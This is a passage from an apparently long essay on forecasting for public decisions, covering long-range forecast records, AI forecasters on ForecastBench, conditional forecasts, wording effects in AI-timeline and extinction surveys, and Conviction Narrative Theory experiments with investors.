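This fits the two-cue judge described earlier, who relies more on other things as the forecast weakens. But the scale could have produced part of the pattern, because most people put the 10-year risk near zero, where steps of ten percentage points can hide differences of opinion. With only 34 people, the rise could also be partly due to chance. And a theory of deterrence is a belief about how the world works, not a framing effect, and it may be right. Relying on it is risky because the 100-year forecasts do not come due until 2097.

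### Why older records teach little

People made long-range forecasts well before 1988. Luke Muehlhauser reviewed them for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy in 2019 and concluded that very little can be learned from them. Many are too vague to score. One forecast from 1964 was that "reliable weather forecasts" would be in use between 1972 and 1988, with no definition of how accurate "reliable" meant. Others are precise but hard to check. A 1967 forecast gave the number of Americans aged 14 and over in 2000, but the two sources that might settle it conflict. Forecasters rarely gave probabilities, and there is usually no simple benchmark to show whether they had picked easy questions. Often nobody planned to check the forecasts, so forecasters had little reason to try hard.

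Proposers can exploit the first of these faults. A promise of a "thriving city centre" by 2066 can influence a vote today, and nobody will ever be able to show it was wrong.

Better data exist for shorter-range forecasts. The Good Judgment Project, which Tetlock helped to lead, ran forecasting tournaments for a research agency of the US intelligence services, mostly on questions one to six months ahead. It scored participants on how well they separated events that happened from events that did not, with 0.5 being no better than chance and 1 being perfect. About 375 days before a question closed, ordinary participants scored close to 0.5. The best participants, known as superforecasters, scored well above it, and were about as accurate at 375 days as at 125. Muehlhauser considers this compatible with accuracy declining fairly slowly at longer range, but adds that nobody can know from these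 data whether it does.

Comparing forecasts over different horizons can mislead because people choose what to forecast far ahead. niplav's *Range and Forecasting Accuracy* analysed about 90,000 forecasts from two public websites, with horizons from a day to ten years. On any one question, forecasts improved as the date approached. Across different questions, however, those with longer horizons received slightly more accurate forecasts, probably because people had asked easier ones. niplav also tried to estimate how far ahead forecasts become no better than chance. For one of the websites, the estimate was 18 years with one type of curve and 75 days with another, so a single figure for how far ahead people can see is unreliable.

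### Economic forecasts that are calibrated but say little

Economists have long runs of annual figures, which students of border disputes lack. In *An Empirical Evaluation of Some Long-Horizon Macroeconomic Forecasts*, Lunsford and West (2024) used 136 series, most running from the 1870s to 2020. The series covered ten variables, including growth, inflation and interest rates, in up to 18 countries. They gave six simple models the first 48 years of each series and had them forecast the average over the next 10, 25 and 50 years, then moved forward a year and repeated this until the data ran out. Each forecast was a range that should contain the true average 68% of the time.

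Some of the models came reasonably close. For variables that tend to return to a stable level, such as growth in GDP per person, the first-order autoregressive model introduced earlier was one of the best. In half of the samples, its ranges contained the actual value between 61% and 80% of the time at 10 years, and between 53% and 78% at 25. For variables that drift, such as interest rates, a model that uses the latest value as its forecast did about as well at 10 years. No model was well calibrated at 50 years. Even the 25-year results rest on limited evidence, despite the number of forecasts, because a century contains only four non-overlapping 25-year periods.

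Calibration is also a modest achievement. In the growth data, the typical fraction carried over from one year to the next was 0.24. If that fraction is right, this year's growth explains less than 1% of the variation in average growth over the coming decade, so the model's range does little more than describe how much past decades have differed. The range is still useful because it gives the judge known probabilities, turning ambiguity into risk. A city could use it to decide how much debt it can safely carry. But these models use only a variable's own past, so they give the same range whichever plan the city adopts.

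### AI forecasters and the 2024 baseline

AI systems caught up with the best human forecasters in 2026, at least over weeks and months. Professional forecasters had beaten the bots in each of four quarterly contests on the forecasting site Metaculus from mid-2024 to mid-2025, according to *AI forecasting in 2026*. In September 2026 an AI won the site's seasonal cup for the first time, and other AIs came second and fifth, according to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*.

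The most systematic comparison is ForecastBench, an ongoing test that asks for the probability of future events. Half of its questions come from data series such as share prices, and half from prediction markets and similar sites. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. For the leading system, from a company called Cassi AI, a test of the hypothesis of equal accuracy gave a p-value of 0.41, far too high to reject it. A high p-value does not prove equality, because it can also result from having too little data. The Institute described the results as more consistent with parity than with AI being ahead. It also warned that it had last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so the comparison depends on a statistical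 extrapolation that grows less reliable with time.

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* (2026) criticized that baseline. The company sells superforecasters' services, so it has an interest in the answer, but its factual points are sound. The superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their answers, whereas they normally discuss questions in teams and revise as news comes in. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), an independent analysis, adds that 39 of them answered once, on 21 July 2024, and that 57 of their 90 market questions had resolved two years later. Working alone matters somewhat less because ForecastBench uses the median of the superforecasters' answers, which cancels some individual errors. The Institute scheduled a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026, which should replace the extrapolation with a fresh comparison.

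A more important problem for judging plans is that ForecastBench shows every forecaster the market price on market questions, while a plan such as a new tram line has no market price to start from. Dominus found that 442 of 527 entries did significantly worse than if they had just repeated the market price. None clearly beat it once he allowed for the number of tests, although Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest. The Institute's own test models, which have fewer tools than the leading entries, typically scored 68 on the benchmark's index when they saw the price. Without it they scored 51.5, barely better than the 50 they would have earned by answering 50% every time.

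The scored horizons are also short. By August 2026 the superforecasters' forecasts could have been open for about two years at most. Cassi's leading entry is dated 10 May 2026 and the Institute announced its result in mid-July, so that entry's forecasts can have had horizons of little more than two months at most. The Metaculus cup covers four months. Yann Riviere, a forecaster at the AI company Mantic, told the Hindustan Times that people probably still forecast better over periods of years, but that competent AI forecasters have not existed long enough for a rigorous test. Beyond a few years, almost all scored forecasts still come from people and simple statistical models.

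ForecastBench has also asked only yes-or-no questions, as Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* points out. A judge comparing journey times needs a full range of outcomes with their probabilities. The Institute planned to start asking for such forecasts in autumn 2026.

### The plan nobody carried out

Nearly all these scores come from questions of the form "Will this happen?" Someone judging plans needs conditional forecasts, one of what will happen if the city builds the tram and another if it adds the bus lanes. As with the two flood walls, only the forecasts for the plan that the city carries out can be scored. If a council considers a dozen plans and adopts one, nobody can score the forecasts for the other eleven, and prediction markets usually refund the bets on them.

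A dishonest forecaster can exploit this. Suppose the true chance of meeting a target for journey times is 70% with the bus lanes and 60% with the tram, but the forecaster wants the tram and so reports 40% for the bus lanes and an honest 60% for the tram. The council builds the tram, so the false forecast for the bus lanes is never tested and doesn't hurt the forecaster's record. This is another reason to keep the world model separate from the proposer.

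Even an honest forecaster with a perfect record can mislead the judge, because the choice of plan is a clue about the state of the world. Suppose the city is equally likely to grow or shrink, and the council usually builds trams when it foresees growth. In the table, the bus lanes are better for the city centre by five percentage points whether the city grows or shrinks.

| | Tram | Bus lanes |
|---|---|---|
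| Chance of a busy centre if the city grows | 70% | 75% |
| Chance of a busy centre if the city shrinks | 20% | 25% |
| Chance that the city is growing, given that the council chose this plan | 80% | 20% |
| Correct forecast of a busy centre, given that the council chose this plan | 60% | 35% |

Over many such cities, the forecasts of 60% and 35% would be perfectly calibrated, but a judge who used them to choose would pick the worse plan. The bias would disappear if councils decided by coin toss, because their choice would no longer be evidence about growth. However, few councils will choose a tram line at random.

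Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026), by the blogger Scott Alexander, describes a possible remedy. A forecaster can estimate the outcome separately for each combination of background conditions, as in the first two rows of the table, and then compare plans under the same conditions. Ten yes-or-no conditions give 1,024 combinations, which is far too many for people but manageable for an AI. However, a condition nobody thought of still biases the answer, and most of the 1,024 estimates will also never be checked against an outcome.

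AI systems also have less of a record on conditional questions. When the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year before Alexander's post, they did significantly worse on these than on ordinary questions. Experts there told him that they expected gradual improvement and that the systems were probably still behind the best superforecasters. To measure conditional forecasting properly, the Institute is using Freeciv, a free version of the strategy game *Civilization*. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and play on, so they see both outcomes and can score the forecasts. This doesn't show how well skill in the game carries over to real cities and governments, though Alexander thinks the gap between ordinary and conditional forecasting might be similar in both.

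### A treaty at 1%

Alexander also received an unwelcome long-range forecast while writing Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (2026). He asked two commercial AI forecasters about a treaty between the United States and China to slow down AI, enforced by cryptographic checks on data centres. One put the chance at 1% and the other at 2.2%. Alexander supports such a treaty, and his movement had recently committed much of its money and energy to bringing it about. He writes that he had an "uh oh" moment, then decided that the question was probably outside what AI forecasters are good at.

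His reason has merit, because the reputation of these systems rests on forecasts of elections, prices and other events a few months away, and a treaty without precedent is a different kind of question. Forecasters who start from base rates have also done badly on AI. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander lists as one of their misses the 5% chance they gave, in the summer of 2026, that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem in mathematics that year. He notes that AI specialists have predicted the course of AI better than superforecasters have.

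The specialists' successes, however, have mostly concerned technology. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, argues that their record on politics is much worse, and a treaty between two rival governments is a political question. Alexander was also less strict with a forecast that did not conflict with anything he had backed. Earlier in the same post, he asked whether Americans would catch half as many colds by 2040. The two systems answered 7% and 8.8%, a human superforecaster said 5% to 10%, and Alexander wrote "not bad!" That forecast looks 14 years ahead and depends on technology nobody has built yet, so it too lies well outside the tested range. Alexander concedes that rejecting the first forecast that challenges his worldview is "a bad look".

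He may not have needed to reject it. A forecast of 1% is an estimate of how likely the treaty is, presumably with people already campaigning for it. Donors need to know how much their money changes that chance. If it raises the chance from 0.5% to 1%, the campaign could be an excellent use of money, given what its supporters think is at stake. If the chance is 1% with or without their money, they should spend it elsewhere. Only a conditional forecast could distinguish these cases, and if the donors give, nobody can observe what would have happened otherwise.

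One blogger's admission doesn't show how often judges behave this way. But his objection can be raised against almost any forecast decades ahead, because hardly any have a track record behind them. A judge who raises it only after seeing the number can keep the forecasts that suit a favoured plan and discard the rest. Deciding how much weight to give the forecaster before asking the question would prevent this.

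## Forecasts of advanced AI: how wording changes the answer

A judge who never sees the proposer's brochure still sees a forecast, and a forecast is an answer to a question that somebody had to word. Forecasts of advanced AI help show how much the wording matters, because researchers have surveyed thousands of specialists and have often asked different people what looks like the same question in different words.

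### Every task or every occupation

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports an October 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI journals and conferences. One randomly chosen group estimated when machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers, and a smaller group estimated the same for every *occupation*. Each person gave three pairs of a year and a probability. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves. The table gives the year in which the average curve reaches 50%, for this survey and two earlier ones.

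| Survey | Every task | Every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

AI Impacts, the research group behind the surveys, ran another in 2024, but its *FAQ* still listed the results as "coming soon" in October 2025. The dates are now mostly of historical interest, but the gap between the columns is still useful evidence of how wording affects forecasts.

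If an occupation is a bundle of tasks, machines that can do every task can do every occupation, so the date for occupations should be no later than the date for tasks, yet respondents put it later. The survey's definition of full automation itself refers to an occupation as a "task". The gap was only ten years for the 10% dates, 2027 and 2037, and wider for the 50% dates. The proportional difference hardly changed, since asking about occupations made the wait 3.5 times as long at 10% and 3.9 times as long at 50%.

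This may not be a pure framing effect, because the two questions differed in more than one word. Only the tasks group had been told to assume that science would continue without major disruption, so anyone who expected a disaster had a reason to give a later date for occupations. The groups had also answered different questions beforehand, which may have made full automation seem harder to the occupations group. That group had just estimated when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and had named a job likely to be among the last to be automated. The tasks group had considered items from a list that included folding laundry and playing Angry Birds.

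In an earlier version of the paper, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) add that people may have counted physical work as part of an occupation but not as a task. Some may also have estimated when employers would actually replace workers, although they were told to consider feasibility, not adoption. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) make the same mistake in a RAND report, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, where they describe the occupations estimate as one that requires economic deployment. Language models drafted most of that report, and the people who checked it did not correct the mistake.

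The 2116 date also depends heavily on the fitted curve. Half of the respondents gave probabilities for fixed dates, usually no more than 50 years ahead, but 2116 was 93 years away. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) examines how the choice of curve and averaging method affects the results. Pooling the answers to the two questions gives 2073, a date that neither group's answers produced on their own.

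### Asking for years or for probabilities

In a cleaner test from the same survey, Grace and colleagues asked some people how many years it would take to reach a 10%, 50% and 90% chance that machines could do every task. They asked others for the chance that machines could do so within 10, 20 and 50 years. Both groups were given the same definition and were estimating points on the same curve. People who gave years put the 50% point 17 years away, in 2040, while the probabilities others gave implied 34 years, in 2057.

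Some of the difference could come from the fitting, since only one format asks for the 50% date directly. But the formats differed in the same direction in 2016 and 2022. The 17-year difference is also larger than the 13-year shift in the combined forecast between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, a period that included the launch of ChatGPT.

Grace and colleagues give the two formats equal weight because they do not know which is more accurate. They also repeat nearly the same wording in every survey, so they can detect a change of opinion even if all the dates are wrong. The 13-year shift is therefore evidence that researchers changed their minds. But a judge who needs to know whether a 25-year plan will mature before machines can do every task will get a different answer from each format.

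### Five per cent or one in 15 million

The largest reported effect of this kind concerns human extinction. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament on global risks for specialists and superforecasters. According to its *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* (2023), the median specialist put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 6%, and the median superforecaster put it at 1%. The Institute also surveyed 912 college graduates, who gave a median of 5% for extinction from any cause and 2% for extinction caused by AI.

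In a follow-up survey, people from the same sample saw ten examples of probabilities before they answered. These included a coin landing tails (1 in 2), death by lightning (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). They then filled in the X in "a 1-in-X chance". The median estimate was now 1 in 15 million for extinction by 2100 and 1 in 30 million for extinction caused by AI.

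Bouchard (2025), in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel"*, puts the change at a factor of 750,000 (5% divided by 1 in 15 million), or 600,000 for AI alone. The public looks five times as worried as the superforecasters when both answer in percentages, but 150,000 times less worried when the superforecasters' 1% is compared with the public's answer in the other format.

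The follow-up changed both the answer format and the examples, several of which were very unlikely events. Either change could have moved the median. In the discussion under the Institute's announcement, one reader proposed separating the two effects by giving some people the rare examples as percentages and others a list of more common events as "1 in X".

Difficulty with small probabilities probably explains much of the effect. Few people need to distinguish 1 in 10,000 from 1 in 10 million, and people asked for a percentage tend to give whole numbers. But rounding alone cannot explain a median of 5%, because someone who thinks the chance is 0.0001% would naturally enter 0% or 1%, as AI Impacts points out. The low answers are not obviously better, since 1 in 15 million, taken literally, would make the end of humanity this century 50 times less likely than one person's death by lightning.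 It seems more likely that most people had no settled number in mind and fitted their answers to the scale they were given.

AI Impacts also doubts that the effect undermines its own surveys. Its author knew of only one observation of the effect, and AI researchers who had thought more about the risks gave similar or slightly higher figures than those who had thought less. This is some reassurance about specialists, but it doesn't directly test whether the effect applies to them. *Input sought on next steps for the XPT* lists better methods for low-probability forecasts among the Institute's research priorities.

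Wording can have an effect this large only on forecasts near zero, since a 50% forecast cannot more than double. But rare disasters are often the reason for making a plan. With 8 billion people alive, a plan that halved the risk of extinction would save 200 million lives on average if the risk is 5%, and about 270 lives if it is 1 in 15 million. The proposer of an expensive safety measure would therefore want the outcome sheet to use percentages, which produce the higher estimate, while the proposer of a risky project would want odds.

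### A panel with three futures to choose from

The Institute now also runs a monthly survey of specialists and forecasters, described in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025). One question described three scenarios for AI at the end of 2030, labelled slow, moderate and rapid progress. In the slow scenario, AI can do about half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person eight hours, and robots can load a dishwasher in some homes. Panelists predicted what share of the panel would say, at the end of 2030, that each scenario best matched what had happened. The average prediction was 28% for slow and 23% for rapid, which leaves about half for moderate.

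Bouchard objected in November 2025 that the slow scenario already included a lot of progress, and that the question had no option for little or no further progress in AI. Someone who reads that the slowest scenario includes household robots may take them as the minimum to expect. Connacher Murphy, one of the report's authors, replied that "best matching" covers anything slower than the slow scenario or faster than the rapid one, and that the panelists could understand this. Some people had even complained that the slow scenario had already arrived. Murphy added that other questions in the survey covered a wider range, and that the Institute was testing the panel for framing effects.

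The objection to the design would hold even if progress turned out to be fast, because a question's wording can bias people towards the right answer as easily as the wrong one. Nobody knows how much the wording affected the panel's answers, if at all. Bouchard argued that asking only one version of a question cannot reveal a bias, which also means that the panel's answers do not prove there was one.

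Bouchard was clearly right about how the Institute reported the answers. In its announcement, *Introducing LEAP*, the Institute said that the average expert saw a 23% *chance* of rapid progress, but panelists had predicted a share of votes. In *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, titotal showed why these differ. Suppose a panelist sees a 60% chance of an outcome that would lead 90% of the panel to vote "slow", and a 40% chance of one that would lead only 10% to do so. The average expected vote for "slow" is 58%, and the most likely vote is 90%. A second panelist, certain that opinion will split evenly, would answer 50% without expressing any doubt about the future. The Institute accepted the point and corrected the report and the announcement.

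*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026), a later study, avoids that problem by asking people for their own probabilities for the same three scenarios. Economists gave an average probability of 61.4% to moderate or rapid progress. However, the study kept slow progress as the lowest option, so any effect of that choice would remain in the new figures.

### Why detailed futures seem likelier

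Each of the panel's pictures describes many separate achievements, and in logic every extra detail makes a picture less likely to come true in full. The probability that A and B both happen is

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B | A)

where P(B | A) is the probability of B if A happens. Since that can never exceed one, the combination can never be likelier than A alone. If a story has ten details, and each has an 80% chance given those before it, the chance that the whole story comes true is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. The words "best matching" spare the panelists this arithmetic. Without them, a reader could take the 23% as the chance that every item in the rapid picture would come true.

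People often judge two events together to be more likely than one of them alone. In 1982 Tversky and Kahneman questioned 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. One group judged how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to break off diplomatic relations the following year, and gave a typical answer of 0.14%. Another group judged the chance of both a Russian invasion of Poland and a break in relations, and gave 0.47%. The invasion supplied a reason for the break, which made the combination easier to imagine even though it was less likely.

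The AI surveys contain similar reversals. The 2023 forecasts were that AI would be able to do every task by 2047 but would not solve a Millennium Prize problem until 2050, although solving mathematical problems is a task. Few respondents necessarily contradicted themselves, because mostly different people answered the two questions, and some may have thought such problems too hard for humans as well. Grace and colleagues also asked about the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe loss of power. The median answer was 5% when the question named no cause, but 10% when it specified a failure to control AI. The doubling exaggerates the difference, because the share of people who answered 10% or more rose only from 47% to 51%, which could be chance.

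In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), his book on the study that also produced the 25-year forecasts, Tetlock describes asking experts to consider several futures in detail, such as different ways in which Quebec might or might not leave Canada. The experts judged each future likelier as they broke it into more specific stories, until the probabilities they gave to mutually exclusive futures added up to more than one. Experts who drew on many ideas usually forecast better than those with a single big theory, but they were more prone to this error because they could see how almost any of the stories might come true.

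Tversky and Derek Koehler had measured the same pattern in 1994 with a question about causes of death in the United States. Students put the chance that a death was due to natural causes at 58%. When they judged heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, the answers added up to 73%. For unnatural causes, the figure rose from 32% to 53%. The detailed estimates totaled 126%.

Unpacking can make a judgment more accurate. More than 90% of Americans die of natural causes, so 73% was closer to the truth than 58%, presumably because the list reminded students of diseases they had overlooked. But a list that unpacks only one side can mislead a judge. Tversky and Koehler's theory treats a judged probability as the support a person finds for one possibility, divided by the support for all of them. Suppose a judge finds support of 1 for the tram succeeding and 1 for it failing, and so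 puts success at 50%. The tram team then replaces "success" with three stories, in which offices, students or shoppers fill the new district, and the judge finds support of 0.5 for each. The judge now puts success at 1.5 out of 2.5, or 60%, despite having learned nothing new about trams. Making the probabilities add up to one does not help, because 60% and 40% already do.

### Putting the question to a world model

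A world model that simulates traffic and returns a journey time in minutes has no sentences for a proposer to rewrite, although somebody still decides which results to report. Wording has more influence on a model that learns from human writing. Most accounts of the AI researcher surveys give only the dates for tasks, so 2047 would appear far more often than 2116 in the training data of a model that learned from them, regardless of which is closer to the truth.

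If people also question the model in ordinary language, whoever writes the question gains some control over the forecast. The sponsor of an urgent retraining scheme could ask when machines will be able to do every task, while an opponent could ask about every occupation. Hiding the sponsor's brochure from the judge would not help, because the wording of the question would already have biased the forecast. It is unclear how far language models share these human weaknesses, but the surveys are reason enough not to let proposers write the queries.

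Whoever writes the questions can ask for the same forecast in several forms. Grace and colleagues asked for both years and probabilities. The questioner could also ask for a percentage and for odds, and describe the outcome first in outline and then in detail. If the detailed outcome is rated more likely than the general one that contains it, at least one of the answers is wrong. Passing such checks proves little, because a model can be consistent and still wrong. Results soon show which wording works best for forecasts a few months ahead, but they will arrive too late for a forecast of 2060, so the outcome sheet for that forecast should show the whole range of answers that the different wordings produced.

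## Investors and experimental subjects: choosing when probabilities are missing

A judge who receives a range of forecasts for 2060 must still choose a plan without agreed probabilities. Professional investors face the same problem every day because nobody can list everything that might happen to a company over the next five years, let alone say how likely each event is. In *Conviction Narrative Theory*, Johnson, Bilovich and Tuckett call this condition radical uncertainty and propose that people deal with it by adopting a story. Radical uncertainty is more severe than ambiguity, in which people at least know the possible outcomes, and it overlaps with deep uncertainty.

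### From a story to a decision

According to the theory, people first look for a story that explains the facts they have. They then use it to imagine what would follow from a choice, notice whether that future attracts or worries them, and act on the feeling. In *The role of conviction and narrative in decision-making under radical uncertainty*, Tuckett and Nikolic (2017) describe a decision that shows each step, made by a fund manager they call Tristan Cooper.

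Cooper was considering a construction company worth about €2 billion. Its shares had fallen after a subsidiary disclosed accounting irregularities, and a computer system that searches for cheap shares had flagged it. The fall fitted two stories. Either the company had made one mistake and the market had overreacted, or more losses were on the way. Cooper visited the chief financial officer, whose explanation seemed decent, and settled on the first story. Johnson and colleagues think that people choose between stories with rules of thumb, such as preferring a simple explanation, and that the story they choose feels right to them.

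Cooper then used the story to imagine what would happen next. The company would have to write off €60 million, or 3% of its value. That would ruin the year's earnings, but the shares would recover afterwards. According to the theory, people usually settle on one such future for each option rather than averaging over several.

In Conviction Narrative Theory, the investor then judges the imagined future by the excitement or anxiety it arouses. This feeling replaces the calculation in textbook economics, where an investor multiplies the value of each outcome by its probability and adds up the results. Cooper became convinced that the investment would bring a gain, and bought the shares.

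Investors also have to keep believing the story while they hold the shares. Six months later the company revealed a second irregularity, of about €50 million. By Cooper's calculations this hardly mattered, and at first he kept his shares. He said this was probably because he trusted the finance chief and thought he was "smarter than everyone else". Then he saw other investors selling, and he sold too, with the shares down about 14%. The shares later recovered all their losses. Tuckett and Nikolic present this as a failure to stay convinced of a sound judgement. But the second irregularity was also evidence for the story Cooper had rejected, and the recovery does not prove that selling was a mistake at the time.

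The finance chief was in effect a proposer, with an interest in persuading people to buy the shares. The accounts could not show whether more losses were coming, so Cooper relied on what the finance chief said.

### What fund managers said about their decisions

Cooper was one of 52 experienced fund managers Tuckett interviewed in 2007 and 2011. The 2007 interviews produced 165 accounts of decisions to buy. Independent coders found that in 45% of these accounts managers credited their own exceptional ability or effort in spotting something attractive, in 39% they described an exceptional opportunity, and in 26% they mentioned proven and reliable management. Across the interviews, 90% of managers told at least one story that made an investment exciting, and 88% told one that calmed a doubt, for example by explaining why the price could not fall far.

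The percentages are hard to interpret because people who are asked to describe a decision tend to tell a story. A manager who had bought shares purely on a spreadsheet's output might still have praised the company's products. The psychologist Nick Chater suspects that people make up such stories afterwards to justify what they did. Johnson and colleagues accept that interviews cannot settle how people think, and rely on experiments for that.

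### Forecasting a share price after the news

Johnson and Tuckett (2018), in *Asymmetric Use of Information About Past and Future*, recruited 225 Americans through Amazon's online marketplace for small tasks and excluded 40 who failed a memory check. About half of the participants owned shares or similar assets. Each person read about four invented companies, such as a software firm with shares at $56, and forecast the share price one day, two weeks and one year ahead. They then read good or bad news about the company's sales and forecast the price again for each date.

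The news had come out an hour before the $56 quotation. Under standard financial theory, the price would already have reflected it, so the news should not have changed the forecasts. Real share prices do tend to drift slightly further in the direction of the news, perhaps by 2% over some weeks or months, but the drift later reverses.

| Average forecast change in share price | 1 day | 2 weeks | 1 year |
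|---|---|---|---|
| Before any news | +1.7% | +4.3% | +8.7% |
| After good news | +6.0% | +10.3% | +16.1% |
| After bad news | −2.8% | −4.5% | −5.9% |
| Gap between good and bad news (percentage points) | 8.8 | 14.8 | 22.0 |

The gap between good and bad news was more than 1.3 standard deviations at every horizon, which is a very large effect for a psychology experiment. The gap also grew with the horizon, although old news should be less useful to an investor for predicting next year than for predicting tomorrow. Some of that growth occurred because all the answers spread out at longer horizons, but the spread roughly doubled between one day and one year, while the gap grew by a factor of 2.5.

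It is less clear that stories caused the gap. People may not have realised that the price already reflected the news, and so expected a company with growing sales to gain value. Johnson and Tuckett predicted more specifically that news about the *next* quarter would move forecasts more than news about the last one, because a story runs towards its ending. The difference was only 0.6 to 1.6 percentage points, or 0.14 to 0.18 standard deviations. It came almost entirely from good news, and for one-day forecasts it could have been chance. Someone who overlooked that the price reflected the news might also care more about future sales than past ones.

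Professionals are less likely to make that mistake, but Johnson and Tuckett's *Narrative Expectations in Financial Forecasting* (2021) found broadly the same pattern at every level of expertise, including among professional financial analysts. The news also changed how people divided their money between investments, partly through the feelings it aroused.

Experiments that kept the price change the same and varied only the reason given for it provide better evidence that stories affect forecasts. People expected the price to move further in the same direction when they read an explanation than when they read none, especially if the cause lay inside the company, such as a bad management decision. Even when the experimenters described the change as random, people expected it to continue to some extent. A proposer who gives a reason for a trend can therefore make people expect the trend to go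 further, even if the reason has no bearing on what happens next.

### Stories when the probabilities are known

In another experiment that Johnson and colleagues describe, participants forecast prices when one government policy was more likely than another. Suppose there is a 75% chance that the central bank will raise interest rates, which would lower share prices by 12%, and a 25% chance that it will do nothing, which would leave them unchanged. Weighting each outcome by its probability gives a forecast of a 9% fall. The participants behaved as if the more likely policy were certain, which here would mean forecasting a 12% fall. Changing the effect of the less likely policy did not change their forecasts.

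In one version of the experiment, participants relied on a single story even though they had been told the probabilities, so missing probabilities cannot be the only reason people do this. Someone judging a plan may do the same with a well-calibrated five-year forecast. But people pay more attention to a less likely possibility if it involves danger or wrongdoing, and experts may be better at keeping several possibilities in mind. In later work, people who ignored the less likely possibility in their forecasts were still less confident when that possibility pointed to a different outcome.

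False precision can also make a story more convincing. People feel more confident about an investment when told it will return 8% than when told it will return between 3% and 13%, even though the middle of that range is 8%. But they trust the forecaster less once the exact figure proves wrong. The risk of losing trust may discourage someone from making exact forecasts of next month's returns, but it is unlikely to deter someone whose proposal promises journeys of exactly 34 minutes in 2066.

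### Whether probability could do the same work

The theory drew 27 published commentaries, several of which defended probability. Cooper's reasoning shows why, because it fits Bayes' rule quite well. Suppose he began 80% sure that the company had made a single mistake. Suppose also that a second irregularity had a 10% chance of appearing if he was right and a 60% chance if the problems were continuing. After the second disclosure, the chance that he was right would be

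(0.8 × 0.1) / (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.6) = 40%

On this account, the two stories are simply hypotheses, and Cooper sold because the evidence had turned against the one he preferred.

Johnson, Bilovich and Tuckett, in *Narratives, Probabilities, and the Currency of Thought*, reply that nobody has a sound basis for the 80%, the 10% or the 60%. People could improvise such numbers if pressed, but the numbers would have little to do with how people behave. People can still judge one story more plausible than another without assigning a probability to either, just as they can see which of two bags holds more black marbles without counting.

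Ford and Kay (2023), in *Psychological frameworks augment even classical decision theories*, argue that classical decision theory may not conflict with the idea that people think in stories. The theory assumes very little about how people think, so a person could think entirely in stories and still choose as it requires. Johnson and colleagues answer that many economists have treated the theory as a description of how people think, and cite Gary Becker's 1968 account of criminals who weigh expected gains. That is a fair complaint about economists, but it does not refute Ford and Kay's argument.

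Greco (2023) makes a sharper criticism in *The small world's problem is everyone's problem*. He accuses the theory's supporters of a double standard, because they fault probability for failing on open-ended problems but praise stories for succeeding on small, tidy ones. Someone who cannot list all the possible outcomes cannot list all the possible stories either. Johnson and colleagues concede that they have no detailed account of where stories come from, though they think people take most of them ready-made from those around them. They add that probabilistic theories cannot easily explain why people treat a likely outcome as certain. But participants in the experiments showing this had a small set of possibilities and often a clear idea of the odds, so their behaviour is weak evidence about open-ended problems.

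The theory is also hard to test as a whole. Johnson and colleagues describe it as explanatory, not predictive, and no one could have used it to predict whether Cooper would buy.

Both sides think stories have some value. A good story contains knowledge about causes that may not be available anywhere else. Someone who explains that shops near tram stops attract more customers has told a judge something about the tram, and the two-cue judge described earlier lost accuracy by ignoring honest descriptions. But stories can also contain false beliefs about causes. People tend to assume that good things go together, such as low inflation and low unemployment, when the opposite is often true.

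Johnson and colleagues think that stories usually serve people well because people revise them when their decisions turn out badly. Cooper had his first correction within six months, but a council that builds a tram line because of a story about 2066 may get none before the councillors who voted for it have retired. Meanwhile, the story can spread because it is memorable or marks people as members of a group. Johnson and colleagues acknowledge that the stories that spread are not guaranteed to be the useful ones.

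### Bets with unknown odds

In simpler problems, people do not always need a story to make a choice. Binmore, Stewart and Voorhoeve (2012), in *How much ambiguity aversion?*, offered people bets on a card drawn from a deck. The players knew how many cards were red, but not how many of the rest were black or white. They could bet on red, with known odds, or on black, with unknown odds.

Binmore and colleagues varied the number of red cards in a deck to find the point at which each player was indifferent between betting on red and betting on black. Players knew how many cards were red, but not how the rest were split between black and white. Suppose two cards in every seven are red, which gives red a 29% chance. If black and white are equally common, each has a 36% chance, so a person who still bets on red seems to be giving up a better chance to avoid unknown odds. That person may instead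 expect few black cards, so the experiment included a second pair of bets, each on two colours, to check for this.

The rule that best fitted people's choices was to treat black and white as equally likely. Dislike of unknown odds, which the researchers had expected to be strong, was only a secondary influence. This shows that when people know the outcomes and lack only the probabilities, many of them act as though the probabilities were equal. It doesn't refute Conviction Narrative Theory, which concerns decisions where people cannot even list the outcomes.

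Assuming equal odds isn't neutral, because the result depends on how someone has divided up the outcomes. In the earlier example, the tram was worth 10 if the city grew and −5 if it shrank, while the bus lanes were worth 2 in either case. With two outcomes, "growth" and "decline", equal odds make the tram worth 2.5, more than the bus lanes. If decline is split into "slow decline" and "fast decline", with the tram still worth −5 in both, its value falls to 0 and the bus lanes become the better choice.

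### Gain and loss wording when the odds are unknown

Relying on stories differs from a framing effect because a story may add new information or new claims about causes. In the 1981 disease problem, people knew the odds. If people become more vulnerable to framing when forecasts fail, the same change of wording should affect their choices more when the odds are unknown.

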